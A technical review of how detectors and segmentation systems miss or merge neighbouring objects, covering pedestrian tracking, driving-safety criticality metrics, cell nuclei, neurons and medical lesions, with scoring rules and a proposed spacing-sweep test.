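1. They placed six virtual lines in each video, with a region about one body height deep on either side.
2. They represented each annotated person by the midpoint of the bottom edge of the box. A move from one region to the opposite one became a reference crossing if the point went at least 0.2 body heights into the new region within two seconds.
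3. They averaged the person's visibility over the second before and the second after, and sorted the crossings into four equal ranges of visibility.
4. They applied similar rules to each tracker's boxes to obtain its list of reported crossings.
5. They matched a report to a reference if both had the same person and direction, were at most one second apart, and lay within one body height of each other.

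The method decides which person a report describes by comparing the tracker's boxes with the annotations over the same two seconds. A box counts for a person if its IoU with that person's annotation is at least 0.5 and at least 0.10 higher than with anyone else's. The method matches the report to a person only if at least half of the boxes, and no fewer than three, count for that person.

A tight box around two people of equal size has the same IoU with both, so under this rule it counts for neither. If the merge lasts through the whole crossing, both people can be counted as missed, with no box linked to them. A simpler rule would credit the box to one of the two.

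He and colleagues developed the method on two videos with 724 reference crossings and then applied it to two more with 3,948. ByteTrack, OC-SORT and BoT-SORT, three common trackers, all received boxes from the same detector, which had not trained on MOT20. The authors of BASE, a fourth tracker, had tuned it on MOT20, and it can also use later frames to fill gaps. Low visibility in the table means below 25%, and high visibility at least 75%:

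| Tracker | First two videos, low | First two videos, high | Further two videos, low | Further two videos, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 46.1% | 98.1% | 32.8% | 95.2% |
| OC-SORT | 38.9% | 98.1% | 18.5% | 92.7% |
| BoT-SORT | 46.7% | 99.0% | 31.9% | 95.2% |
| BASE | 63–64% | 99.5% | 78% | 99% |

Before running the main test on the further videos, the team wrote down the criteria for confirmation. On each video, each of the three trackers with the shared detector had to recover at most 70% of the low-visibility crossings and at least 90% of the high-visibility ones. All three met both conditions. This protocol limited later choices in the analysis, but it was not a blind prediction, because the team had already seen baseline results on these videos. They scored BASE on them afterwards, outside the protocol.

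The next question is where the missing crossings went. For each one, the method checks whether the tracker's output contained a box linked to the person, whether the track moved from one region to the other (a "possible crossing"), and whether a later check rejected it. These are the low-visibility misses on the further two videos:

| Tracker | No linked box nearby | Linked box, no possible crossing | Not far enough past the line | Not accepted as the right person | Other | Total |
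|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 117 | 52 | 34 | 54 | 30 | 287 |
| OC-SORT | 165 | 111 | 37 | 17 | 18 | 348 |
| BoT-SORT | 118 | 64 | 38 | 48 | 23 | 291 |
| BASE | 26 | 28 | 25 | 8 | 5 | 92 |

Across all four trackers and both pairs of videos, the first two columns account for 47% to 79% of the low-visibility misses. The detector is not responsible for every case in the first column. OC-SORT has 48 more cases there than ByteTrack although both received the same boxes, so in at least 48 cases one tracker produced a usable box and the other did not. He and colleagues also note that a badly placed box or an ambiguous match can put a crossing in this column.

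Removing the later checks for BASE on the first two videos helped little. BASE then recovered 127 or 128 of the 180 low-visibility crossings instead of 114 or 115, depending on how one reads its coordinates, but the share of its reports that matched a reference fell from about 96% to 77%. Replacing the detections with the annotated boxes helped far more, and a tracker the team had tuned then recovered 173 of the 180. The annotated boxes also fit exactly, so this test doesn't show how much of the loss came from missing boxes alone.

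In another test, the team deleted half of each person's annotated boxes. When the deletions were scattered, 89.6% of crossings were still counted, but when the deleted boxes were consecutive, only about 22% were, partly because the counting rule discards the record of which side a person was on after a gap of more than half a second. The number of people missed in the count can therefore differ greatly at the same frame-by-frame recall.

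The reference crossings are uncertain because the bottom edge of a full-body box marks where the annotator thought the feet were, and in a crowd other people often hide the feet. Two of the researchers watched video of 88 sampled crossings. At first, both confirmed only 18 of the 34 low-visibility crossings, and the total rose to 25 after discussion with AI answers on display. ByteTrack had missed 8 of the first 18 but none of 18 confirmed high-visibility crossings, so doubtful references alone do not explain why it missed more at low visibility. The exact moment of a crossing was harder to confirm.

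The percentages apply to crowd counting in four videos, where many crossings share the same scene and crowd. They can't be used to predict how often a car would miss a partly hidden pedestrian. The method can still be used for driving. A tester can list people who step into the car's path, sort them by visibility, and check how far each one got through the system.

### Weighing a miss by its danger

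Missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead is worse than missing one on a distant pavement, but recall counts both misses equally. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides measures of danger into those based on time, distance, and reachability (where each party could get to). The most common measure is time to collision, the distance between the two parties divided by the speed at which it shrinks.

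Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. If the missed object keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration is:

a = v² / (2(R − vt))

Here *v* is the closing speed, *R* is the distance, and *t* is the delay before the brakes act, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The score of a miss is the highest value of *a* during the miss. They call values below 2 m/s² safe and values above 6 m/s² imminent danger.

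Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) is 20 metres from a standing pedestrian. To stop 3 metres short of the pedestrian, it must brake at 2.9 m/s². If the detector misses the pedestrian for half a second, 15 metres remain and the car must brake at 4.2 m/s². After a full second, it must brake at 7.1 m/s². A tester should record the length of a miss in seconds rather than frames, because one second is two annotated frames in the nuScenes driving dataset and ten in Argoverse 2.

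Kaul and colleagues applied the measure to three systems that detect vehicles in 3D. In nuScenes, 70% to 84% of missed vehicles fell in the safe range. Across both datasets, 65% to 93% of all errors, including false detections, stayed below the thresholds for critical errors. Ranking by time to collision would have picked out different cases, because 42% of the 3,237 missed vehicles that required more than 3 m/s² never had a time to collision of two seconds or less.

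The number of dangerous misses depends heavily on which objects the method counts as being on a collision course. The main version includes any vehicle that could reach the car within five seconds under ordinary acceleration, regardless of lane. It rated 2,946 missed vehicles in nuScenes as critical or worse. A stricter version, which follows one predicted path per vehicle, reduced that number to 47. About 90% of the critical missed cars in the main version were not in the car's path, and half of them were more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find cases to inspect, not to certify that a system is safe.

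Another metric, *EPSM* (2025), combines time to collision with the likely severity of the crash. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) accounts for how long the system took to detect an object, and treats an object as critical when it is closer than a required safety distance.

These weights are not designed for merged detections and can overstate their harm. If two pedestrians stand 0.7 metres apart, the system may report one object midway between them. Kaul and colleagues match an output to an object if the two centres are within 2 metres of each other, so one pedestrian would count as found and the other as a dangerous miss. But a car that brakes for the merged object would stop for both. The danger rises if one pedestrian steps forward while the system still follows the pair as one. For each miss, the tester should note whether another output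 covers the missed person and whether the two people later separate.

A miss is also less dangerous if another sensor detects the object, but a system's total misses don't show whether one did. On nuScenes cars, a system with lidar and cameras had 3,865 misses and 3,440 false detections, while CenterPoint, which uses lidar alone, had 3,554 misses and 40,172 false detections. Kaul and colleagues used the same score threshold for every system, which makes some stricter than others, so these counts don't show that cameras cause misses.

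The camera's output has to be compared with the lidar's object by object. The four sets that Theodoridis and colleagues use to compare two detectors would work here. The tester can weight the objects missed by both sensors according to distance and duration. Multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate how often both sensors miss an object, since a van that hides a pedestrian from the camera often hides them from a lidar on the same roof.

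### Monitors that predict misses while driving

All these scores need annotations, so a car can't compute them on the road. A run-time monitor is meant to flag likely misses without them. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) looked for disagreements. If a tracker predicts a car where the detector reports none, or if only one of two side-by-side cameras yields a detection, the detector may have missed the object. They then used a small classifier to separate real misses from other disagreements, based on features such as the object's size and its overlap with other boxes.

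On KITTI, another driving dataset, this classifier reached an average precision of up to 0.94, compared with 0.87 for treating every disagreement as a miss. The score covers only the disagreements. If the detector misses a car in every frame and in both cameras, there is no disagreement to classify. The same would be true of a pair of cars that it always merges.

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, average the detector's internal features over the whole image at each of four backbone stages. They train a small transformer on these averages to predict whether the detector has missed at least one object in the frame. They evaluate the predictions with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen frame with a miss gets a higher score than a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing would give 0.5.

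| Dataset and detector | AUROC | Frames with a miss that LFA overlooked | Same, for a monitor using only the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.912 | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.842 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.805 | 13.2% | 33.3% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.716 | 3.1% | 4.2% |

LFA had the highest AUROC of the four monitors in every test, but on KITTI with DETR, at the thresholds used, it left over three times as many bad frames unflagged as the simpler monitor did. A monitor can also leave few bad frames unflagged by raising alarms often. For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, a larger and more varied driving dataset, the published F1 score implies that about 31% of flagged frames had no annotated miss. Some of these alarms may be correct, since Keser and Knoll show flagged frames in which the annotators had overlooked a vehicle.

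The monitor gives one answer per frame and does not locate the missed object. On a busy street, where almost every frame contains some distant miss, it would raise an alarm nearly all the time. Training it only on dangerous misses, with weights like those of Kaul and colleagues, might make it more useful, but the published tests count every missed object equally.

### Two recalls involving linked vehicles

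Official recall records describe two cases in which driverless cars misread linked vehicles. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop, but then the rear section blocked the car's view of the front. The software predicted that the front section would keep pulling the rear forward, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed down. Cruise attributed the collision to this prediction error.

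In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it took up part of a second lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes the defect as a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. It lists the cause as "not reported", and nothing in the report points to a missed or merged detection. In the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, blamed the persistent mismatch between the directions the two trucks faced.

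Motion prediction failed in both cases, so neither collision is evidence of how often detectors lose objects. The collisions do show that detecting objects correctly isn't enough when the objects move together. A detection test also needs an explicit rule for whether linked vehicles, such as the two sections of an articulated bus, count as one object or two.

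## Testing on touching cells and neighbouring lesions

Driving tests mostly compare boxes, but medical tests more often compare masks because doctors and biologists need to know a structure's size and shape as well as its position. In many medical systems, a network first labels each pixel as nucleus or background, or each voxel (the 3D equivalent of a pixel) as lesion or healthy tissue. Separate software then turns these labels into a list of structures.

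### From a pixel map to a list

The usual method is connected-component labelling. The software gives an unnumbered foreground pixel a new number, then spreads that number to neighbouring foreground pixels, and to their neighbours, until there are no more to reach. It repeats this until every foreground pixel has a number, and treats pixels with the same number as one structure. The result depends on which pixels count as neighbours. In 3D, a voxel has 6 neighbours if they must share a face, and 26 if sharing an edge or corner is enough. The 6-neighbour rule merges fewer structures because those that touch only at an edge or corner stay separate.

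Suppose two nuclei of 1,000 pixels each lie close together, and the network labels every pixel correctly except for 20 background pixels in the gap. These 20 pixels form a bridge, so the software reports a single object of 2,020 pixels. The usual measure of pixel accuracy is the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas:

Dice(A, B) = 2 × area(A ∩ B) / (area(A) + area(B))

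For the whole map, this gives 2 × 2,000 / (2,020 + 2,000) = 0.995, which is almost perfect. But the merged mask has an IoU of only 1,000 / 2,020 = 0.495 with each nucleus. If a match requires an IoU above 0.5, neither nucleus counts as detected.

If the nuclei measure 1,500 and 500 pixels instead, the Dice score is the same, but the merged mask has an IoU of 0.743 with the larger nucleus, which counts as one hit and one miss. The merged mask matches the larger nucleus only if that nucleus is bigger than the smaller nucleus and the bridge combined.

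Nuclei that touch directly don't even need a bridge. Connected-component labelling merges them although every pixel is right and the Dice score is 1.

### Scores that compare structures

Graham, Vu and colleagues (2018), in *HoVer-Net*, proposed panoptic quality (PQ) as the standard score for nuclei. It multiplies a detection score by a measure of how well the matched masks fit:

PQ = TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN) × (average IoU of the matched pairs)

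TP is the number of matched pairs, FP the number of outputs without a match, and FN the number of annotated nuclei without a match. The first factor is called detection quality. If the masks within each list don't overlap, an output can have an IoU above 0.5 with at most one nucleus, so the matching is unambiguous.

An older score, the aggregated Jaccard index (AJI), pairs each annotated nucleus with the predicted nucleus that has the highest IoU with it. The numerator is the sum of the pairs' intersection areas. The denominator is the sum of their union areas, plus the areas of any predicted nuclei that were never paired.

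The table gives all three scores for the example. In the last row, the mask of the detected nucleus extends 10 pixels into the missed one.

| Output | Dice | AJI | PQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 + 1,000 pixels, merged by a bridge | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0 |
| 1,500 + 500 pixels, merged by a bridge | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 1,000 + 1,000 pixels, one missed | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| The same, with a 10-pixel overlap | 0.671 | 0.336 | 0.660 |

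PQ penalises a merge of two equal nuclei far more than a complete miss of one of them, although both errors leave the list one nucleus short. AJI is the same for both merges, but when a nucleus is missed, the 10-pixel overlap with its neighbour's mask lowers AJI by a third. The overlap links the missed nucleus to that mask, so the mask's whole area is counted twice in the second total. Graham and colleagues call this over-penalisation. In their example, two predictions that differed by a few pixels had AJI values of 0.479 and 0.641, but PQ values of 0.680 and 0.686.

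The majority rule described earlier counts merges separately, which none of these scores does. An output that covers most of each of two annotated nuclei is a false merge, and an annotated nucleus that covers most of each of two outputs is a false split. Under this rule, each of the two merged examples in the table counts as one merge of two nuclei, whatever the sizes of the nuclei.

### What NucEval corrects

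Mahbod, Woitek and Shen (2026), in *NucEval*, offer four corrections to the standard scores for nuclei:

- **Vague areas.** The evaluation ignores regions where even experts can't draw reliable outlines. It also drops any nucleus or output that has more than a quarter of its area in such a region.
- **Image weights.** Each image counts in proportion to its number of nuclei, so an image with three nuclei no longer weighs as much as one with a hundred.
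- **Overlaps.** Where two nuclei overlap, the shared pixels belong to both. Some datasets assign them to whichever nucleus comes last in the annotation file.
- **Borders.** The evaluation ignores a zone that extends one pixel to either side of each annotated outline.

Mahbod and colleagues trained three networks on NuInsSeg, a set of stained tissue images with 30,698 annotated nuclei from 31 organs, and scored them with and without the corrections (all values in percent):

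| Network | Dice | Detection quality | PQ | PQ with all four corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer-Net | 80.3 | 70.4 | 53.4 | 64.1 |
| HoVer-NeXt | 82.6 | 72.1 | 54.2 | 64.9 |
| CellViT | 81.9 | 74.5 | 56.4 | 68.4 |

The border zone has the largest effect, adding 5 to 6 points on its own. Any rule that ignores difficult pixels raises scores, so the increase alone doesn't show that the corrected score is a better measure. The corrections can also change how methods rank. In a re-evaluation of four teams from the MoNuSAC challenge, the second and third teams swapped places, and the winner led the new runner-up by only 0.05 points.

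Agreement between human annotators gives a baseline for these scores. On CryoNuSeg, a smaller dataset, two annotators agreed with each other at a PQ of only 50.8% under the standard rules, and HoVer-NeXt scored 48.1%. With the three corrections that the dataset allows, the annotators reached 63.9% and the best network 59.2%. Much of the shortfall from 100% therefore comes from disagreement about outlines rather than lost nuclei.

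Two of the corrections can hide merges from a test. The vague areas include densely packed nuclei with indistinguishable boundaries, where merges are most likely. The border zone can also hide part of a merge. Suppose a model merges two nuclei of 1,005 and 995 pixels across a gap two pixels wide. The zone removes the bridge between them, but both nuclei keep the same label. The merged object's IoU with the larger nucleus then rises just above 0.5, and PQ rises from 0 to about 0.33 although the nuclei are still merged. A tester should therefore count merges before applying the corrections, and report those in vague areas separately.

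### Ways to keep touching nuclei apart

Kromp, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning architectures for generalized immunofluorescence based nuclear image segmentation*, give several reasons why nuclei merge in fluorescence images. Light from outside the focal plane blurs the gaps between nuclei. A tissue section has depth, so nuclei at different levels overlap in the flat image. Nuclei in one clump can also differ in brightness, which makes methods that separate them by intensity fail.

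One remedy is boundary weighting, which gives mistakes on border pixels more weight during training. U-Net, a network widely used in medical imaging, introduced it to keep touching cells apart. Kromp and colleagues also created training images by pasting real nuclei on top of one another, so that the networks had to learn to separate them.

Other remedies change what the network predicts. DCAN predicts the outlines separately and subtracts them from the nuclei. DIST predicts a distance map, which has a peak inside each nucleus. It then applies the watershed algorithm, which treats the map as a landscape, floods it from chosen starting points, and draws a border wherever two floods meet.

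For each nuclear pixel, HoVer-Net predicts the horizontal and vertical distances from the nucleus's centre of mass, scaled from −1 to 1. Where two nuclei touch side by side, the horizontal value jumps from one end of the scale to the other, because the right edge of one nucleus meets the left edge of the next. The software detects these jumps and uses them to guide a watershed. Training adds a penalty when the predicted jumps differ from the true ones.

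Graham and colleagues compared these methods on two datasets with many overlapping nuclei:

| Network | How it separates nuclei | Kumar: Dice | Kumar: PQ | CoNSeP: Dice | CoNSeP: PQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | no special step | 0.811 | 0.407 | 0.796 | 0.270 |
| SegNet with watershed | watershed | 0.811 | 0.506 | 0.793 | 0.335 |
| U-Net | boundary weighting | 0.758 | 0.478 | 0.724 | 0.328 |
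| DCAN | predicted outlines | 0.792 | 0.492 | 0.733 | 0.256 |
| DIST | distance map | 0.789 | 0.443 | 0.804 | 0.398 |
| Mask R-CNN | one box per nucleus | 0.760 | 0.509 | 0.740 | 0.460 |
| HoVer-Net | horizontal and vertical distances | 0.826 | 0.597 | 0.853 | 0.547 |

The networks also differ in size and design, so most rows don't isolate the effect of the separation method, but the two SegNet rows do. Adding the watershed step to SegNet left the Dice score almost unchanged but raised PQ by 0.099 on one dataset and 0.065 on the other. On CoNSeP, plain SegNet labelled pixels better than Mask R-CNN but had a much lower PQ.

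These results are from 2018, but HoVer-Net remains competitive. In the 2026 comparison by Mahbod and colleagues, its PQ was only 3 points below that of CellViT, a newer network based on a vision transformer. Testing on new tissue makes a bigger difference than the choice between these networks. When Graham and colleagues trained HoVer-Net on Kumar alone, its PQ on the CoNSeP images was 0.408, compared with 0.547 after training on CoNSeP itself. A published score is therefore a poor guide to performance on slides from another laboratory.

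StarDist avoids connected components by predicting a polygon from every cell pixel, so a few wrong pixels in a gap add some poor polygons instead of joining two nuclei. The method assumes that straight lines from a point inside the nucleus can reach the whole outline, which holds for round nuclei but not for strongly curved ones.

General cell models, such as Cellpose, are designed to work on many kinds of cell without retraining. Cellpose predicts a direction towards the cell's centre for each pixel, then groups the pixels whose paths end in the same place. A broadly trained model isn't always the best choice for a particular tissue. Mahbod and colleagues point out that in the recent PUMA challenge, specialised networks beat methods built on foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data.

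Another approach, *Topograph*, penalizes exactly the pixels that change the number of objects. During training, it lays the prediction over the annotation and divides the image into connected regions of correct and incorrect pixels. An incorrect region is harmless if it borders exactly one region of correct foreground and one of correct background, as a slightly thick outline does. A bridge between two nuclei borders two regions of correct foreground, so it is penalized. Because the penalty is averaged over the region's pixels, a 20-pixel bridge counts as much as a large error.

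### Why merged neurons cost more than split ones

Connectomics maps the wiring of brain tissue from electron microscope images. Neurons are long, thin and tightly interwoven, and people have to correct the automatic segmentation by hand. According to *Autoproof* (2025), merges generally take more manual effort to fix than splits, so developers often tune their models to produce fewer merges, even though this causes more splits. A person can repair a split by working through pairs of fragments that the software proposes, but repairing a merge requires cutting a large object apart in the right place.

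The score used in *Flood-Filling Networks* (Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues, 2016) reflects this difference. People first trace each neuron as a skeleton, a chain of points joined by edges. An edge counts as split if its two ends lie in different output segments, and as merged if its segment also contains part of another skeleton. If a bridge fuses two neurons of 100 edges each, all 200 edges count as merged, whereas a single break in one of them makes only one edge count as split.

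They tested four methods on a block of songbird brain with 5,234 edges. GALA and CELIS are programs that join the fragments left by a watershed:

| Method | Correct edges | Merged | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary network and watershed | 87.7% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| The same, with GALA | 96.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| The same, with CELIS | 93.2% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| Flood-filling network | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

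CELIS left half as many split edges as GALA but three times as many merged ones, which lowered its total score. The flood-filling network grows one neuron at a time from a starting point and can't add a voxel to that neuron after rejecting it, which favours splits over merges. It needed about 33 times as much computation as the boundary network.

Counting rules can also reward merging. An earlier method counts merges in each output segment as the number of skeletons in it minus one. If two segments each contain parts of neurons A and B, the count is two. Fusing the two segments reduces the count to one, although the segmentation is worse.

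When a tester has no annotations, an object's shape can still suggest a merge. Rolnick, Meirovitch and colleagues (2017), in *Morphological Error Detection in 3D Segmentations*, trained a network to recognise merged neurons by shape alone, using neighbouring neurons that they had merged on purpose. It classified 71% to 92% of test locations correctly, depending on the segmentations used for training and testing. Among the 300 largest objects in a new sample, it flagged 33 from a simple segmentation program and 15 from a more advanced version. It also flagged a glial cell, a type of brain cell missing from its training data, so an unusual shape does not prove a merge.

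Counting cells requires different weights, because a merge lowers the total by one and a split raises it by one. These errors can cancel out, so the total can be correct even when the software has separated the cells incorrectly.

### Counting patients, lesions and false alarms

Medical papers usually call recall "sensitivity". Patient-level sensitivity is the share of affected patients in whom the software marks at least one lesion. Lesion-level sensitivity is the share of all lesions that it finds. If each patient has four lesions and the software finds each with probability 0.6, independently of the others, lesion-level sensitivity is 60% but patient-level sensitivity is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%. A system that merged all four lesions into one mark in every patient could reach 100% patient-level sensitivity.

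Some patient-level measures don't depend on where the mark is, so a false alarm in the wrong place can count as a success. A test of neighbouring lesions therefore needs lesion-level results that take location into account.

Lesions in the same patient aren't independent, because they share the scanner, the image quality and often the type of disease. With s lesions per patient and a correlation r between them, the effective number of lesions is the total divided by 1 + (s − 1)r. If 50 patients have four lesions each and r is 0.3, the 200 lesions carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling patients rather than individual lesions.

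Lowering the score threshold finds more lesions but also produces more false positives. A free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting lesion-level sensitivity against the average number of false positives per scan. A common summary averages the sensitivity at seven points on this curve, starting at one false positive in every eight scans and doubling the rate each time until it reaches eight per scan.

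*Tri-Reader* (Tushar and Lo, 2026) uses this summary to test a system that finds lung nodules (small round spots that may be early cancer) in CT scans. The system combines two detectors with two classifiers that estimate cancer risk. The comparison detector is widely used and was trained on an older public dataset.

| Test set | Scans | Nodules | Average sensitivity, older detector | Average sensitivity, Tri-Reader | Tri-Reader at 1 false positive per scan |
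|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLCS benchmark (US) | 198 | 294 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DLCS private (US) | 419 | 651 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| LNDbv4 (Portugal) | 155 | 377 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| IMD-CT (China) | 2,032 | 2,032 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

At one false alarm per scan, Tri-Reader missed between a fifth and about half of the nodules. Most of the missed nodules were small. In the Portuguese scans, the nodules it found averaged 6.5 mm across, and those it missed averaged 4.1 mm.

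The results provide little evidence about clustered nodules. The largest test set has as many nodules as scans, so it can contain few annotated pairs, if any. Tushar and Lo break down their results by size, diagnosis and agreement between radiologists, but not by distance to the nearest nodule. A tester could add this breakdown by sorting nodules by the gap to their nearest neighbour, divided by the average diameter of the two.

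The matching rule also affects how a merged mark is scored. Some evaluations accept a mark if it lies within one nodule radius of the nodule's centre. If two nodules of equal size touch, a merged mark midway between them is exactly one radius from both centres, so the result depends on rounding. If there is a gap between the nodules, the mark hits neither and counts as a false alarm in addition to the two misses.

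### When the number of nodules changes a patient's care

Merging can change a nodule's apparent size as well as the count. Two touching nodules, each 4 mm wide, merge into an object 8 mm long and 4 mm wide, with a mean diameter of 6 mm. Radiologists generally treat a solid nodule of 6 mm or more as actionable, meaning that it could affect the patient's follow-up.

Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared the output of a commercial tool in routine use at Massachusetts General Hospital with radiologists' reports for 650 consecutive scans. An experienced radiologist reviewed the disagreements. The tool agreed fully with the report on the presence, number, size and location of nodules in 104 scans (16.0%). It made an error about an actionable nodule in 340 scans (52.3%), and 180 of these were detection errors. In the remaining 206 scans, its errors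 concerned only less important nodules or features, and it got the number of nodules wrong in 81 of them.

This is a strict measure, since one wrong detail makes the whole scan count as a disagreement. The share of serious errors may also be too high, because two of the published examples of missed "actionable" nodules measured 4 mm and 2 mm, below the usual limit of 6 mm. The study doesn't separate merged nodules from other counting errors. It covers a single product, so its results can't be generalized to all lung software.

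When cancer has spread to the brain, doctors consider the number of tumours in choosing between precisely targeted radiation and treatment of the whole brain. The reference count can be uncertain when two tumours lie side by side, as in the brain scans where one of three experts outlined two metastases as one.

Scoring software can also erase the gap between neighbouring lesions. *Automated Detection of Multiple Sclerosis Lesions on 7-tesla MRI* (2026) uses the rules of BraTS 2023, a brain tumour segmentation challenge. Before counting lesions, the software expands every predicted and annotated mask by two voxels. Lesions separated by a gap of up to four voxels then touch, and connected-component labelling would count them as one. This avoids penalizing small breaks within a lesion, but the test can no longer detect when a model merges two lesions that close together. For adjacent metastases,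 a tester should count lesions from the original expert labels, without expanding them.

### Confluent lesions in multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis (MS) damages patches of the brain's white matter. Doctors use the number and total volume of these lesions for diagnosis, prognosis and monitoring. Newer diagnostic signs, such as a small vein at a lesion's centre, require software to outline each lesion individually. But neighbouring lesions often grow together into a confluent lesion, and connected-component labelling then counts them as one.

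Whole-image scores don't show whether a model has missed or merged lesions. *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models* (2026) found that Dice scores for individual small lesions correlated only weakly with the overall Dice score. *TimeLesSeg* (2026) therefore also reports a lesion-level Dice score, but only for lesions over 3 mm³. These limits differ between papers and affect the lesion count, so a test report should state them.

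In *ConfLUNet*, Wynen, Gordaliza and colleagues (2025) identified a more basic flaw in published tests. Of 114 studies since 2014, 61 reported lesion detection, and nearly all of these used connected components to list both the reference lesions and the predicted ones. Two lesions that had grown together therefore counted as one in both lists, and the merge was scored as a correct detection.

Wynen and colleagues instead had a trained annotator outline each lesion separately and a neurologist check the outlines. They define a confluent lesion as a connected region that contains parts of at least two annotated lesions, and call each of those lesions a unit. Their 63 patients had 973 lesions, 199 of them units. A prediction matches a lesion if each is the other's best match and their IoU is at least 0.1. Even with this low threshold, a predicted region that merges units can match only one of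 them.

They compared three ways of listing the lesions:

1. Connected components, applied to the output of a standard segmentation network.
2. A splitting method, applied to the same output. It assumes that the network's lesion probability is highest at the centre of each lesion, so it treats every local peak as a separate lesion and assigns each voxel to the nearest peak.
3. ConfLUNet, a network that also predicts where the lesion centres are and, for each voxel, an arrow to the centre of its own lesion. The software follows the arrow and assigns the voxel to the nearest predicted centre.

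The 13 test patients had 41 confluent units in total:

| Method | Dice | PQ | Units found | Precision for units | Average error in a patient's lesion count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected components | 69.0% | 37.5% | 17 of 41 (41.5%) | 100% | 4.7 |
| Splitting at peaks | 69.5% | 36.8% | 38 of 41 (92.7%) | 65.5% | 11.4 |
| ConfLUNet | 69.0% | 42.0% | 32 of 41 (78.1%) | 91.4% | 5.1 |

The three methods have almost the same Dice score, but connected components missed more than half of the units and ConfLUNet missed about a fifth. Splitting at peaks found the most units but also cut many single lesions into several, which lowers its precision for units.

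Connected components merged the most lesions but had the smallest error in the lesion count, so a tester who looked only at the count would prefer it. About 43% of its detections were false, and these raised the count while merges lowered it.

The test is small, and one patient had 24 of the 41 units, so the percentages depend heavily on that patient. But Wynen and colleagues also ran three existing segmentation tools on all 63 patients, and those results support the main finding. Among patients with confluent lesions, connected components found on average only 30% to 41% of the units, while splitting at peaks found 69% to 80%. Neither test covers the most severe cases, because the team excluded two patients whose lesions had grown together so much that experts could not tell them apart.

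How a paper averages its results can also hide merges. When Wynen and colleagues averaged over the 13 test patients instead of pooling the units, the sensitivity of connected components for units rose from 41.5% to 70.8%. Six of those patients had no confluent lesions, and the scoring rule gives each a sensitivity of 100%. The average for the other seven is about 46%.

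## Building controlled tests by moving, adding and removing neighbours

In ordinary photographs, people with close neighbours are often also smaller or partly hidden, so sorting photographs by crowding doesn't isolate the neighbour's effect. To isolate it, the tester can edit an image by adding, moving or removing a neighbour while leaving one object, the target, exactly where it is, then run the detector on both versions. A target that is small or badly lit is equally so in both versions, so a change in the output must come from the edit.

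Pasting a neighbouring person into a picture also adds a cut-out edge and covers some background, so the tester needs further control images to rule these out as causes of any change in detection.

### A spacing sweep

A spacing sweep repeats the comparison at a series of distances. For pedestrians, it could run like this:

1. Collect images that show one isolated person with free ground beside them, and run the detector on each. Keep the people it misses, because an added neighbour can also turn a miss into a hit.
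2. Paste in a second person of the same height, with the centres 2 box widths apart, then 1.25, 1 and 0.75.
3. At 0.75 widths the boxes overlap, so make two versions. Put the neighbour behind the target in one, which leaves the whole target visible, and in front of it in the other.
4. Repeat the series with an object of another class but similar size, such as a rubbish bin, and with a plain grey shape that has the pasted person's outline.
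5. For every image, record whether the target has a box of its own, and that box's score and IoU. Save the boxes below the score threshold too, since they help to trace the cause.

A merged box must not count as the target's own, even where ordinary matching would credit it to the target.

This table uses invented numbers to show how to read a sweep. Each number is the count of targets, out of 200, that had their own box. Without a neighbour, 190 did.

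| Distance between centres, in box widths | Person | Bin | Grey shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 189 | 190 | 190 |
| 1.25 | 184 | 187 | 188 |
| 1 (boxes touch) | 172 | 184 | 186 |
| 0.75, neighbour behind target | 150 | 181 | 184 |
| 0.75, neighbour in front of target | 118 | 150 | 154 |

When the boxes touch, the detector loses 18 targets with a person as the neighbour, 6 with the bin and 4 with the grey shape. The edge and the covered background therefore account for about 4 of the 18 losses. Since the bin causes only 6, most of the rest come from the neighbour being a person. The last two rows separate the effect of overlap from that of hidden pixels. Moving the grey shape from behind the target to the front causes another 30 losses, and moving the person the same way causes another 32, so hidden pixels do about the same harm whatever hides them.

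As when comparing two detectors, the tester should also compare the results pair by pair. Suppose that, with touching boxes, 20 targets had their own box beside the grey shape but not beside the person, and 6 had their own box beside the person but not beside the grey shape. If both neighbours were equally harmful, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1 of 100 such tests.

Testers should repeat the whole series with the scene shifted by a few pixels, because the results may depend on where the two objects fall on the detector's feature grid.

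In fluorescence images of nuclei, it is better to paste a neighbour by adding its brightness to the existing image than by replacing pixels. Blurred light from both nuclei adds up in the gap between them, so replacing pixels makes the gap darker than a real one and therefore easier to detect.

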